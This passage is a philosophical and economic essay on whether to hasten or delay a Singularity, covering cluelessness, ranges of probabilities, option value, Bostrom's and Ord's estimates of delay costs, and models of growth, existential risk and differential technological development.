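Someone has to decide how fast to develop AI, even if nobody can forecast whether a Singularity would be good. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of its alternative. Someone in this position could go with a best guess, ignore effects that nobody can foresee, rely on near-term effects, or suspend judgement. They could also wait in the hope of learning more, which is a good idea if people learn something they can still use.

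### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) retells a story about a boy who saved another boy from drowning in the Danube. The rescuer later ran the music at Passau's cathedral, and told his successor that the boy he had saved was Adolf Hitler. Few acts look better than rescuing a drowning child, but if the story is true, this rescue may have led to millions of deaths.

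In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that nearly every act has enormous effects that nobody can foresee. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his reasoning. Many important acts, such as killing someone or having a child, change which people will exist. Trivial acts often do too, because delaying a couple by a few seconds can change which child they conceive. That child will affect other people, who will affect others in turn, so the foreseeable consequences of an act are a tiny fraction of its total consequences. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, hardly anyone can tell which acts are right. Lenman added that, by this standard, we could not tell whether even Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust was wrong. Since that decision was plainly wrong, he concluded that consequentialism, which judges acts by their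 consequences, must be false.

Hilary Greaves accepts much of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). She denies that distant effects fade like ripples on a pond or that they cancel out. If 10,000 later effects each add or subtract one unit at random, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero, and with a million effects, about 800. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping an old woman across the road will turn out for the best.

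But Greaves thinks people should choose by expected value, which removes the problem. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might do so too, through an exactly matching chain of accidents. The two possibilities are equally likely, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the woman's need is still a reason to help her. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman that shares his paper's title, also argues that high stakes we can't see don't change ordinary judgments about expected value.

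This answer relies on the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle because it can contradict itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf. The principle seems to give a 50% chance that the book is red, since it either is or isn't, but if there are ten possible colours, it also seems to give 10%. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since everyone uses one when they assume that an unfamiliar coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between cases where the principle is safe to use and cases where it isn't, and argues that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

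Greaves calls these cases simple and thinks the serious problem lies in complex ones. In a complex case, there are specific reasons to think one act's indirect effects will be much better than another's, specific reasons to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good. Foreign money might also make governments less inclined to provide health care themselves.

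If a company hastens a Singularity by releasing a model a day early, different people will meet and different children will be born, and nobody has any reason to think those children will be better or worse than the ones who would otherwise have been born. But there are also specific arguments for and against an earlier date. An earlier Singularity might cure diseases sooner and arrive before a nuclear war. It would also leave less time for safety work, and it might give lasting power to whichever government or company happened to be ahead. Considerations like the danger of a nuclear war and the difficulty of giving an AI good values are not symmetrical, so inconclusive arguments about them don't justify setting the odds of a good outcome at exactly 50%.

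### A range in place of a probability

When the evidence does not single out one probability, Greaves suggests, a rational person might keep all the probabilities that the evidence leaves open. Suppose that a Singularity's outcome will be worth either +100 or −100, and the chance *p* of the good outcome is anywhere from 30% to 70%. Then

expected valence = 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100

which runs from −40 to +40.

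This is different from thinking that the chance is 50%. Someone who is sure it is 50% puts the expected valence at exactly 0, so a small bonus, such as new medicines that made the transition worth 5 more whatever else happened, should lead them to favour it. For someone with the full range, the same bonus moves the expected valence to between −35 and +45, so they still can't say whether the transition is good.

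Greaves considers three rules for choosing with a range of probabilities. The first permits an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so it permits either bringing about the Singularity or preventing it. The second is stricter and forbids an act if any alternative is better at even one probability, so it forbids both. Under the third, there is no fact about whether either choice is permissible. Greaves tentatively prefers the third as an account of why such decisions feel uncomfortable, but someone who has to make one can't use that rule to decide.

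Mogensen defends a version of the permissive rule called maximality, under which a person should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability. He applies it to two charities. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish, while the Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about the total good need not prefer the second, even though it looks far better, if nobody can rule out that its bed nets raise the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, perhaps by changing the pace of technology. He cites Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk by that much could be worth more than a hundred billion billion lives.

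He suspects that efforts to reduce the danger from AI are no better off, because there is little evidence that they work. He admits he can't prove that anyone's probabilities must be so spread out, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are right. But he knows of no decision theory that gives serious weight to both the long-run future and the depth of people's ignorance and still supports those rankings.

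Maximality can allow a person to turn down a sure gain, a problem Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose an event has a probability anywhere from 30% to 70%, and a person is offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But the first bet has an expected value of −$2.50 if the probability is 70%, and the second has the same expected value if it is 30%. Maximality therefore allows the person to refuse each bet in turn and give up the $5. A stricter rule is to judge each act by its lowest expected value, which avoids the mistake in this case. But under that rule the Singularity scores −40 however good the best case might be, and Mogensen thinks rationality can't require such pessimism.

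People can disagree widely about how likely a transition is to be good and still agree on the value of delaying it. Suppose everyone agrees that a delay would raise the chance of a good outcome by three percentage points, which is worth 6 units, and would do 5 units of harm in the meantime. They would then all put the net value of the delay at 1 unit, even if they disagreed about how likely a good outcome was to begin with.

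| Chance of a good outcome without delay | Expected valence without delay | Expected valence with delay | Value of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −40 | −39 | +1 |
| 50% | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 70% | +40 | +41 | +1 |

The delay is better at every probability, so even maximality recommends it, though nobody knows whether the transition itself is good. But people are also unsure how much a delay would help. If it might change the chance of a good outcome by anywhere from −1 to +3 percentage points, its value ranges from −7 to +1, and the choice is unclear again. Still, the effect of a few years' safety work is easier to estimate than the value of the whole future, and that effect is what matters for timing.

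### Best guesses and foreseeable effects

Many people would reply that everyone has to choose, so they may as well use their best guess. Someone whose range is 30% to 70% might settle on 55%, which makes the expected valence +10. This keeps them from refusing both of Elga's bets. An old tradition in probability theory, that a rational person always has a definite degree of belief, also supports this approach.

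A guess of 45% would have been just as reasonable, and would have made the expected valence −10. DiGiovanni (2026) objects in *Cluelessness* that having to choose isn't a reason to choose one act over the other. Defenders of best guesses answer that people's intuitions are probably at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni thinks nobody has direct evidence of this for questions about the total good, and that an intuition is just one more piece of evidence to weigh. He is right that a best guess can be arbitrary, but an arbitrary guess does little harm if people check whether other guesses in the range would change the decision. In the table above, any guess from 30% to 70% leads to the same delay.

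Setting aside effects that nobody can foresee works well for simple cluelessness but badly for complex cluelessness. Nobody needs to worry about which children a product launch will cause to be born, but ignoring the chance that an early Singularity would entrench a dictator means dismissing a specific argument because it is hard to weigh. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) gives a more hopeful reply to Lenman, arguing that certain patterns of action tend, for statistical reasons, to have better consequences. Honesty and keeping the peace might be such patterns. Hastening a Singularity is harder to assess this way, because a Singularity will probably happen only once.

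People could also rely on near-term effects, since they can at least see some of those. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, tests this reasoning. The distant future could be far larger than the near future, but it is also far harder to predict. If predictability falls faster with time than importance grows, people should base their decisions on near-term effects.

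Tarsney focuses on attempts to put the world into a lasting state it would not otherwise have entered. Such an attempt has to meet four conditions. The state must be much better than the alternative, people must be able to make it more likely, it must last, and the alternative must also last. Preventing extinction is a natural example, because both survival and extinction can last a very long time. An attempt that only hastens an improvement is different, because the world would have reached the same state anyway.

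Tarsney compares two models, one in which humanity settles other star systems and another in which it stays on Earth and stops growing. The case for putting the long run first looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value. On some plausible assumptions, though, that case depends on minuscule chances of astronomical gains, and many people refuse to base their decisions on such chances. He also assumes that everyone should have precise probabilities, so his results don't answer Mogensen. They do show that the difficulty of predicting the future is not enough by itself to justify ignoring it.

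Considering only near-term effects would not settle whether to hasten or delay a Singularity. An early Singularity might cure people now dying of disease or kill everyone within a few years, and both are near-term effects. On the figures given earlier, a year's delay saves lives only if it lowers the risk of extinction by roughly one percentage point. People who ignore the distant future therefore still need to forecast how much a delay would reduce that risk. Forecasting this is a smaller problem than estimating the value of the whole future, but they may be clueless about it too.

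### Possibilities nobody has thought of

All of these calculations assume that people can at least list the possible outcomes. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that they can't, a problem he calls unawareness. Some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and people have imagined others only in outline. "Misaligned AIs take over", for example, covers an enormous variety of futures, and nobody can say how good the typical one would be.

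DiGiovanni argues that even if unknown possibilities canceled out, as the old woman's descendants do, a single discovery would upset the balance. Someone who learned of a new danger in hastening AI would have some reason to suspect other dangers like it, but that reason would be hard to weigh against the reasons for suspecting undiscovered benefits. He also argues that people who try to do as much good as possible have repeatedly found considerations that made a seemingly good plan look bad, and that there are probably more to find.

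Unawareness affects both how good an outcome would be and whether a plan would lead to it. Suppose a safety project moves ten percentage points of probability from a world run by AIs to one run by kind people, and one point to a world run by cruel people. If the AI world is worth 0 and the kind one +100, the project is worth 10 − 1 = +9 when the cruel world is worth −100, but 10 − 20 = −10 when it is worth −2,000. The project is ten times as likely to succeed as to backfire, but its value is unclear because nobody knows how bad the cruel world would be.

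DiGiovanni concludes that no one can justify preferring one act to another based on their total consequences for everyone. On this view, people should suspend judgement about which act has better total consequences, and act on other values, such as honesty and compassion, that do not depend on what happens in distant parts of the universe.

One objection is that everyday decisions also involve vague and unimagined outcomes, yet people aren't clueless about whether to look before crossing the road. DiGiovanni answers that people become clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In familiar matters they understand the causes well or have often succeeded before, but neither is true of a Singularity. This test is reasonable, though people can disagree about when a choice is arbitrary. Greaves notes that the arguments are also inconclusive when people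 decide whether to go to war, have children or give up caffeine. Most people manage to make these decisions, and she wonders whether excessive worry about the grander cases is a mistake too.

The argument is most convincing when applied to the total value of a universe over billions of years, and much less convincing to someone who cares mainly about people alive now. Suspending judgement also does not stop development. A government with no view on whether a Singularity would be good must still decide whether to approve the next data centre, and if it does nothing, companies will decide when a Singularity happens.

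### What waiting is worth

Economists developed their standard argument for waiting under uncertainty by thinking about the environment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wild area that a developer wants to build on. Nobody yet knows what the area will be worth in its natural state. If people preserve it, they can still build later if they find that it has little value, but once they build, they can't bring it back if they find that it was precious. Waiting therefore has extra value because it lets people use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and writers on AI usually call it option value.

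Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain how the sum works when waiting reveals the truth. Let *B* be what people gain by going ahead now instead of later, *p* the chance that the project turns out well, and *L* the loss if it turns out badly. Waiting gives up *B*, but it avoids the loss in the bad case. People should go ahead at once only if

*B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

The inequality can hold, so irreversible acts are sometimes right. In this model, taking future knowledge into account never weakens the case for waiting, but it may not strengthen it enough to justify waiting.

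Suppose that a Singularity is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, that preventing it is worth 0, and that waiting subtracts 5.

| Choice | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Act now | 0 |
| Wait, then learn the truth | +45 |
| Wait for a signal that is right 60% of the time | +5 |
| Wait, but nobody can act on the lesson | −5 |

Suppose a Singularity is equally likely to be good, worth 100, or bad, worth −100. Stopping it is worth 0, and waiting to learn more loses 5. If waiting reveals the truth, people go ahead only in the good half of cases, which is worth 50 before subtracting the loss from waiting. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, going ahead after good news is worth 60 − 40 = 20. Good news comes half the time, so waiting is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The signal must be right more than 55% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile. If the Singularity will happen whatever people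 learn, waiting only loses 5.

Learning more is useful only if it could change the decision. Someone who starts out 80% confident of a good outcome values acting now at +60. After bad news from the 60% signal, they would still be about 73% confident and would still go ahead, so waiting for it would only reduce the value by 5. If waiting revealed the truth, it would be worth 80 − 5 = 75, which is more than 60, so they should wait.

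Option value can also help people who can say only that the probability of a good outcome is between 30% and 70%. If waiting reveals the truth, it is better than acting now across the whole range. At 30%, waiting is worth 25 and acting now is worth −40. At 70%, waiting is worth 65 and acting now is worth +40. With the 60% signal, however, someone who starts at 70% would go ahead whatever the news, and so should not wait, while someone who starts at 30% should certainly not act now. Uncertainty can therefore make the option to wait valuable and still make it hard to tell whether a weak signal is worth waiting for.

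Whether people can learn about AI by waiting depends on where the knowledge comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish knowledge that people can get without starting a project from knowledge they can get only by starting it. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If people can learn only by starting the project, that is a reason to do some of it. How much they need to do depends on whether a small trial, such as a single test well, would provide enough information.

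AI involves both sorts of learning. Researchers can study today's models for years without building larger ones, but they may not find out how a more capable system behaves until they build one. This partly supports Bostrom's suggestion of developing a capable system quickly and pausing briefly before its full deployment. It also means that a halt to all AI research could sacrifice as much as a more selective delay, while researchers learned much less. A small test is useful only if it is safe, and people might not be able to recover from testing a sufficiently dangerous AI.

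People must also be able to stop when the news is bad. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises this objection to the related argument that humanity should keep itself alive now because it can decide later whether its future is worth having. That option matters most in dystopias, whose inhabitants are least likely to have the power or the wish to use it. Waiting before a Singularity is more promising, because the people who get the bad news would be living in a world like today's. But they may have competitors who won't stop, or investors who don't want to. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that anyone can act on bad news is above 10% when the wait reveals the truth, and above 50% when it provides only the weaker signal.

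Finally, a delay must leave the choice open. A temporary ban could become permanent, or a war could destroy the civilisation that was waiting. If there is a 20% chance that the opportunity disappears and leaves the world at 0, waiting to learn the truth is still worthwhile, at 0.8 × 50 − 5 = 35, but waiting for the weaker signal is worth only 3. The losses are larger if the opportunity passes to reckless builders or the waiting world ends in disaster. In its account of quasi-option value, the OECD points out that costs as well as benefits can be irreversible. The clearest example here is that people who die during a delay will not benefit from anything humanity learns.

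### Which default ignorance supports

Barnett thinks that ignorance gives no special support to delay, although people who want to slow AI down often call caution the sensible default when so much is at stake. He argues that an AI civilisation might prove more valuable than a human one, so a delay that keeps humans in charge could lock in the worse future. He therefore considers acceleration as reasonable a default as delay. He would decide by the effects on people now alive, which he thinks favour acceleration. He also warns against letting a 51% chance that delay is better settle the policy, since the next argument could easily lower it to 49%.

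His symmetry argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks high stakes alone are a reason to wait. If a Singularity might be worth +1,000,000 or −1,000,000 with equal probability, its expected value is still 0. The usual reply is that delay is easier to reverse. A government that delays AI and then finds it was too cautious can lift the restrictions, but once a superintelligence has taken control, it may be impossible to reverse the decision to build it. This difference exists even if the odds of a good outcome are exactly even, as in the example where waiting is worth 45 and acting now is worth 0. It also partly answers his worry about changing policy at every new argument, because a person who is waiting can still change their mind.

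In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) describes a precautionary principle based on this idea, in which people pay a premium to keep their options open while they gather information. If the premium is too high, keeping those options open is not worth it.

Barnett objects that every act is irreversible in some sense, and that the argument for waiting amounts to a general rule of delaying large changes. Such a rule would have counted against some very good changes, including the abolition of slavery. But option value depends on how hard a change is to undo and how much people can learn first, not on its size alone. Nobody needed another decade of research to find out whether slavery was wrong, and every year of waiting did terrible and irreversible harm to the people enslaved. There is much more left to learn about AI. But if a delay is so badly run that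 nobody learns it, or nobody can use what they learn, people lose out by waiting and gain nothing in return, and Barnett's default is better.

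## Changing the speed of progress and changing its direction

Barnett wants to choose between acceleration and delay by their effects on people now alive. Counting future people too makes the loss from a delay far larger, and the possible gain larger still. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates both. People who accept his figures can still disagree about whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and some of them think the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the pace of progress.

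### The cost of delay and the gain from safety

Bostrom began with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has about 10¹³ stars. He supposed that advanced technology could use each star to power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of minds that could run at once is then

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

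If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay forfeits 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Readers who doubt that a computer could host a person can use a lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. Under that assumption, delay forfeits more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could realistically change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. Suppose that colonisation would succeed with probability *p* and that the good future would then last *T* years. A delay of *D* years that raises the probability by Δ breaks even when

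(*p* + Δ)(*T* − *D*) = *pT*, so *D* = Δ*T* / (*p* + Δ)

If *T* is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the delay could last at least 10 million years before it did more harm than good. If the chance of success was only 50% to begin with, it could last nearly 20 million.

The calculation needs several premises:

- Value adds up across lives, so that a vastly larger population of happy people is vastly better. Bostrom thinks it is enough if some significant part of what matters works this way.
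- Later lives count about as much as earlier ones. If people discount the future by 1% a year, all of it together is worth only 100 years at full value. A percentage point of safety then justifies one or two years of delay, assuming that success was at least 50% likely.
- Future lives are worth living on the whole.
- The good future would last for something like a billion years, and a failure would be permanent.
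- The delay actually lowers the risk.

The last premise is the hardest to establish for any real delay. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by only about one part in 100 million. But if it lowers that chance even slightly, perhaps because a nuclear war comes first, it does harm on the same enormous scale. Bostrom's calculation is a good reason to care more about risk than about dates, but it doesn't establish which date is safest.

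It also gives less guidance to someone who takes a person-affecting view. Bostrom thought such a person should balance safety against speed, since people now alive can enjoy a great future only if they live to see it. He considered it overconfident to put their chance of doing so below about 1%.

### The future as an area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a more general way to compare earlier progress with safer progress. He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value humanity produces per year, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. For a classical utilitarian, the height would be happiness minus suffering, but the same picture works for other moral theories that allow value to be added up over time. He does not discount later value, because he thinks people matter equally whenever they live.

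He then considers four simple changes to the curve. An advancement moves the whole curve earlier, so that humanity reaches every later stage perhaps a year sooner. A speed-up compresses it, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain adds the same amount to every future year, as saving a species from extinction might. An enhancement multiplies the value of every future year, which could happen if better values became permanent.

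In the table, *v*₀ is the value of a year now, *v*ₑ the value of a year at the end of humanity's future, *a* the value of an average year, and *T* the number of years left. The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations that hold for small changes.

| Change | Added value if the end date is fixed | Added value if the end comes sooner too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advancement by *d* years | (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d* | −*v*₀ × *d* |
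| Speed-up by a factor *k* | (*v*ₑ − *a*) × (1 − 1/*k*) × *T* | −*a* × (1 − 1/*k*) × *T* |
| Gain of *g* a year | *g* × *T* | Timing unchanged |
| Enhancement by a factor *f* | (*f* − 1) × *a* × *T* | Timing unchanged |

An advancement of one year is worth the same whether the time humanity lasts (*T*) is a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also reaches a higher yearly value. The value of a gain scales with *T*, and the value of a speed-up or an enhancement scales with both *T* and the future's yearly value.

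Reducing a near-term existential risk works like an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. If humanity could last a million years and would spend most of them at a high plateau, advancing all progress by a year would be worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks raising the chance of survival by that much is far easier, since advancing progress by a year might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

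A speed-up would be worth far more than an advancement with a fixed end date if the final years were much better than average, but speed-ups are hard to cause. Farming made later progress faster, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought forward a change that was coming anyway. The same may be true of a Singularity. If somebody will build superintelligence regardless, a company that builds it two years early advances progress by two years without changing its long-run pace. The company could still have a permanent effect by changing whether humanity survives or which values guide the world afterwards.

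### When the end of humanity moves too

In the table, whether an advancement is good or bad depends on what ends humanity's future. Ord develops this point in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. The usual case for progress assumes that the future never ends. If life keeps getting better, reaching every stage a year sooner makes all later years better. A dying sun would end the future on the same date however fast people progressed. But if humanity will destroy itself soon after inventing some terrible weapon, faster progress brings both the weapon and the end forward.

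Suppose that humanity has four years left, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that people could advance all progress by one year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advancement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **10** |
| Advancement, fixed end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | **14** |
| Advancement, end comes sooner too | 2 | 3 | 4 | none | **9** |

If progress is advanced by a year and the end date is fixed, people exchange a year worth 1 for a year worth 5. If the end also comes a year sooner, they lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. If progress is instead delayed, so that people spend an extra year at the present level, the total falls to 7 with a fixed end date and rises to 11 if the end also moves back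 a year.

The result changes if the present year has negative value. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in the world today should want to skip the year even if the end comes sooner.

Ord doesn't say which sort of ending is more likely, but his formulas show how likely a fixed end date would have to be. If the chance of a fixed date is *q*, an advancement of *d* years adds

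*q* × (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d* − (1 − *q*) × *v*₀ × *d* = (*q* × *v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d*

This is positive when *q* is greater than *v*₀/*v*ₑ. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present, a chance of just over 10% is enough. On the total view, the final years of a civilisation spread across the galaxy could be billions of times as good, so a tiny chance would be enough.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* defends progress on similar grounds. A civilisation that only an outside event could end would probably have lasted longer, spread further and governed itself better than one that destroyed itself. If both endings are equally likely, most of the value lies in worlds ended by outside events, where progress helps. The essay grants that the conclusion could reverse if self-destruction were 15 times as likely and the worlds ended by outside events only 10 times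 as valuable. But on Ord's formula, whether a small advancement is worthwhile doesn't depend on the total value of each world. At odds of 15 to 1, the chance of a fixed end date is one in 16, and advancing progress is worthwhile if a final year would be worth more than 16 present ones.

The essay raises a worse problem for its own conclusion. People who hurry tend to be careless, so haste might turn a world that would have lasted into one that destroys itself. On the million-year figures above, raising the near-term risk of extinction by only about one part in a million would cancel the benefit of advancing progress by a year. The case for advancing progress in general therefore depends almost entirely on how faster progress affects that risk.

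### Growing out of danger

Faster progress might reduce the risk by shortening a dangerous period. Ord notes that skipping a year of development might also skip that year's danger. Suppose the world has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year at its present stage, and the future is worth 10,000 times as much as the present year. Skipping the year loses the value of that one year but saves, on average, 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 times as much.

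Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build an economic model around this possibility. In its simplest version, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If a dangerous stretch of development takes 40 years at the present pace, with a risk of 0.5% a year, and the risk is negligible afterward, the chance of surviving it is *e*^(−0.2), or about 82%. At twice the pace, it takes 20 years and the chance rises to *e*^(−0.1), or about 90%. People living through the acceleration would face each danger for less time, though they might think the world was becoming less safe because new dangers would arrive sooner.

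If the danger never fades, a catastrophe eventually happens at any pace, so faster growth has no effect on the long-run chance of survival. Stopping progress is eventually fatal whether or not further progress would make the danger fade, because even a small yearly risk becomes a near certainty if it continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

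The simple version gives no reason to expect the danger to fade, so they add a government that can trade consumption for safety. Let *A* be the most that people could consume and *x* the fraction they actually consume. They give up the rest through safety spending or bans on risky production. In the model,

yearly risk = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles *A* and people keep consuming the same fraction *x* of output, the risk doubles. If they instead hold consumption constant and spend all the extra output on safety, *x* halves and the risk becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half, of what it was.

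At first people are poor and badly want more consumption, so they choose it over safety. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, and they spend more on safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls as a result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in which pollution rises as countries industrialise and falls once they can afford to clean up. Faster growth brings the safer years forward. The prospect of a richer future also gives people more reason to protect it now.

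The result holds only if β is greater than α. If it isn't, people can't reduce the risk without giving up more and more of what they already consume. Each doubling of consumption must also add less to welfare than the previous one did. Otherwise people never spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. The government must balance consumption against safety sensibly, but it doesn't have to care much about distant generations.

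With growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the simulated chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, while halving the yearly risk at every future date would raise it to about 81%. So even in a model that favours growth, making each stage safer could matter much more than reaching the next stage sooner.

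### Whether the model covers a Singularity

The model fits dangers that last as long as a technology does, such as the danger of living with nuclear weapons. Bostrom calls this state risk and contrasts it with transition risk, the danger of moving to a new technology. Much of the danger from a Singularity seems to be transition risk, since a single badly designed superintelligence could end humanity.

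Suppose progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, whether they take five years or fifty. Speed matters if it changes how dangerous each experiment is. If the yearly risk rises with the square of the pace, doubling the pace makes the yearly risk four times as high for half as long, which doubles the total risk.

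Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration can raise transition risk, lower it, or leave it unchanged. A good policy response makes acceleration more likely to lower the risk, because one safety measure can sometimes cover many experiments. For instance, testing sewage for new pathogens protects people from every laboratory in a city. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so their model exaggerates how much safety measures can be shared. They present this part of their work as a limited exploration.

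In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest rate may then be finite, and could be lower than the present rate, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

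Some readers draw much stronger conclusions from the model. 2PM concludes that people should outrun risk instead of waiting for it to pass, and *AI acceleration* warns that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner deny that their work is an argument against regulating risky technology. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because richer people accept severe regulation. They also study faster technological progress in general, whereas a race to superintelligence speeds up one technology that may be unusually dangerous.

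Critics of Aschenbrenner's earlier draft doubted that wealth would lead to safety. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one critic objected that countries develop dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and would keep doing so however much they consumed. A participant in the same discussion noticed that faster growth appeared to raise the risk of extinction over the first 100 years, the period that matters if AI will decide humanity's fate within decades. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review written with Trammell's input, advised readers against changing their views much on the basis of the draft.

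Superintelligence could also remove the government that the model relies on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger of growth, the safety measures may never come. Growing rich enough to want safety does not help if people no longer control how the world spends its wealth. The model gives a good reason not to halt technology for ever while other dangers continue, but it does not show that an earlier Singularity would be safer.

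### If safety work cannot keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration itself is fatal. Suppose safety measures improve over time at a rate that growth can't change, and reduce the yearly risk by a factor that grows with the square of the time elapsed. If the danger from technology grows only as fast as the square root of time, the total risk is limited and humanity may survive. If acceleration makes the danger grow with the square of time, the safety measures only offset that growth, so the yearly risk never falls and a catastrophe becomes certain.

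Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, had already argued that AI might be like this. FAI means "friendly AI", or AI whose goals are good for people. He still thought economic growth would be good in a future of steady progress, but he made an exception for AI because a richer economy puts more researchers and computers to work on it.

He expected this to help unsafe AI more than safe AI. Developers might assemble an unsafe AI from many parts that separate teams could build at the same time. Safe AI probably depends on insights that build on each other, so adding people helps less. Unsafe designs would also benefit more from raw computing power. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* quotes his conclusion that "higher economic growth speeds up time and this is not a good thing".

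For example, suppose that building an unsafe superintelligence takes 1,000 years of one researcher's work, which can be divided among any number of people. Working out how to make one safe takes 20 one-year steps that must be done in order. With 40 researchers, the unsafe project takes 25 years, so the safety work is finished five years early. If growth doubles the number of researchers, the unsafe project takes 12.5 years, but the safety work still takes 20 and is finished 7.5 years too late.

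Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive if safety work is more sequential. That was easier to believe in 2013, when much of the work was theoretical, than it is now. Many safety researchers today run experiments on existing models. They can run these experiments in parallel, and could not have run them before the models existed. AIs doing research might also complete a sequence of steps faster than people could. But this speed is useful only if the results are reliable, and people may need time to check them.

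The reason growth slows also matters. A commenter in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would hurt the world economy but speed up military research. Research is such a small part of the economy that many other influences could affect it more than overall growth does. Prosperity might also help with safety, if it makes people better educated and more careful. Slowing the whole economy would therefore be a very indirect way to gain time for AI safety, and it would harm many people who have nothing to do with AI.

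### Choosing which technologies come first

Since changing the pace of the whole economy is so imprecise, people could try to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a principle of differential technological development. *Differential technological development* quotes his later wording, which recommends slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that reduce it. Even if people eventually invent everything possible, they may be much safer if a defence arrives before the weapon it counters.

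Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a complete defence against it in 15. Each year between the two dates carries a 1% chance of catastrophe.

| Change | Dangerous technology | Defence | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |
| Advance both by a year | Year 9 | Year 14 | 4.9% |
| Develop both twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5% |
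| Develop only the dangerous one twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 15 | 9.6% |
| Bring only the defence forward by three years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2.0% |

Doubling the pace of all research shortens the period in which a dangerous technology exists without a defence against it, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. But if the defence can't keep up, as Yudkowsky feared, doubling the pace nearly doubles the risk. Bringing the defence forward by three years reduces the risk more than doubling the pace of all research does, and doesn't change when the dangerous technology arrives.

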